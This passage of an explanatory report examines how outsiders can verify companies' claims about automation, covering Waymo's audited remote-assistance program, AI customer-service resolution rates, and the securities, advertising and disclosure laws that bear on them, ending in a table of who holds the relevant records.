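Waymo let one outside organization, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance program in 2025. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the auditors spent several days at one of its facilities and examined training, daily operations and cybersecurity. They also checked whether staff were giving assistance or driving remotely, and whether Waymo followed AVSC's best practice. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it followed the best practice, and that it knows of no other company that has had such an audit.

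The audit is useful evidence on one disputed point, whether Waymo's staff drive the cars remotely. An auditor who watches remote assistants at work and inspects their tools can tell whether they have controls for steering and braking. The audit is therefore much better evidence than Waymo's statement alone that its staff do not drive.

The audit is weaker evidence about how well or how often the staff help. It assessed Waymo against a best practice that the industry wrote, and Aurora says it "led the charge" in defining remote assistance for that document. A company can follow the best practice even if its cars request help every mile. Waymo's account of the audit gives the auditors' conclusion but not the evidence behind it, and includes no request rate, staffing count, response times or error rate.

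The wrong answer in Austin came in January 2026, after TÜV SÜD's audit. The audit may still have been correct, since even well-trained people make errors, but the wrong answer shows why the error rate matters more than whether a training program exists.

An auditor could estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of answers in Waymo's logs with the cars' video. If 1,000 answers contained no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size. Even so, a fleet that received 10,000 answers a day from staff could get up to 30 wrong ones. The auditor would therefore need a larger sample of answers that could endanger people, such as those about red lights and school buses, and could skip most of the cabin checks.

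### Weaker checks on customer service

No US agency collects regular reports on how many customer service conversations AI agents pass to employees. Outsiders have to rely on contracts and on general laws against deception.

#### Bills and clients' records

A company that pays for each resolved conversation has a good reason to check the count. It can read the transcripts, as bosbeest did with Fin's. But a billing dispute settles only whether the seller followed its own rule for counting a conversation as resolved, so the company can be right that problems went unsolved and still have to pay.

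The client's other records, such as refunds, later phone calls and staff hours, are better evidence. But the client has little reason to publish what it finds, and a manager who promised savings from AI may prefer not to examine the records closely. Each client also sees only its own conversations, so none can verify Fin's average resolution rate.

Salesforce's help site and Klarna's assistant lack even this check. Each company runs the service, counts the results and announces them. Salesforce's figures also advertise a product it sells.

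#### Securities and advertising law

Salesforce and Klarna are listed companies, so they risk an SEC investigation if they mislead investors about AI. The SEC's case against Presto shows that this can include misleading claims about how much of the work people do. But the SEC usually acts years later, and only if the false statement would have mattered to investors. Auditors check a company's accounts, but these do not include resolution rates or estimates, such as Klarna's, of how much staff work an AI assistant does.

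The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US advertising law, expects a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, whose software could supposedly replace human customer service representatives. The complaint focused on the company's promises to small businesses about earnings and refunds, so the case is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat an inflated resolution rate. A competitor can also sue a company over false advertising, and the court could then order that company to hand over its logs.

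These laws work best against a clear falsehood, such as Nate's alleged claim that its software made purchases that people were actually making. A company that counts a case as resolved whenever the customer doesn't reply, and says so in its documentation, has probably not lied, so the laws work poorly against resolution rates that are accurate under a generous definition like this one.

#### Laws on disclosing AI and reaching a human

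Several laws require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI:

- The European Union's AI Act has required this since August 2026, unless it is obvious.
- California prohibits the use of an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A conversation about a refund may fall outside this rule.

Other rules concern access to a person. Since June 2026, EU law has given people who buy financial services online the right to human help if the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that lets customers of large companies ask for a person, and gave companies a year to adapt. The law sets a target of answering 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to disclose the use of AI and, on request, to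 transfer customers to a person in the country.

These rules protect customers from companies that present a machine as a person, whereas Presto and Nate presented people's work as a machine's. A customer who reads "You are chatting with an AI agent" does not learn from it that an employee has to approve her refund, and none of these laws requires a company to publish how many conversations its employees finish.

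The right to speak to a human could still produce useful evidence. If a regulator enforces Spain's three-minute target, companies will need records of how many customers asked for a person and how long they waited. Those records would help show whether a low hand-off rate means that the AI agent is solving problems or that employees are hard to reach.

### Who holds the records

The last table lists the main kinds of claim and the records that could test each one. Contractors also hold some of Waymo's records, because outside companies employ its remote assistants in the Philippines.

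| Claim | Records that could test it | Who can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi service drove a given number of driverless miles | Vehicle logs and safety monitors' shift records | State regulators in California |
| The cars rarely need remote help | Logs of requests and answers | The CPUC, but only for stops of at least 30 seconds |
| Remote staff advise the cars and do not drive them | Remote assistance software and session logs | An auditor with access, or investigators after a crash |
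| About 70 remote assistants are on duty | Payroll, shift and login records | Nobody outside the company and its contractors, unless it gives them access |
| Emergency workers seldom have to move the cars | Retrieval records, and police and fire reports | Cities, as far as their own staff write the incidents down |
| An AI agent resolved a given share of a client's conversations | Transcripts, refund records and later contacts | The client |
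| A seller's AI agent resolves a given share across all its clients | The seller's combined conversation data | Only the seller |
| AI does the work of a given number of employees | Payroll, case volumes and handling times | The company, or the SEC if it suspects that investors were misled |
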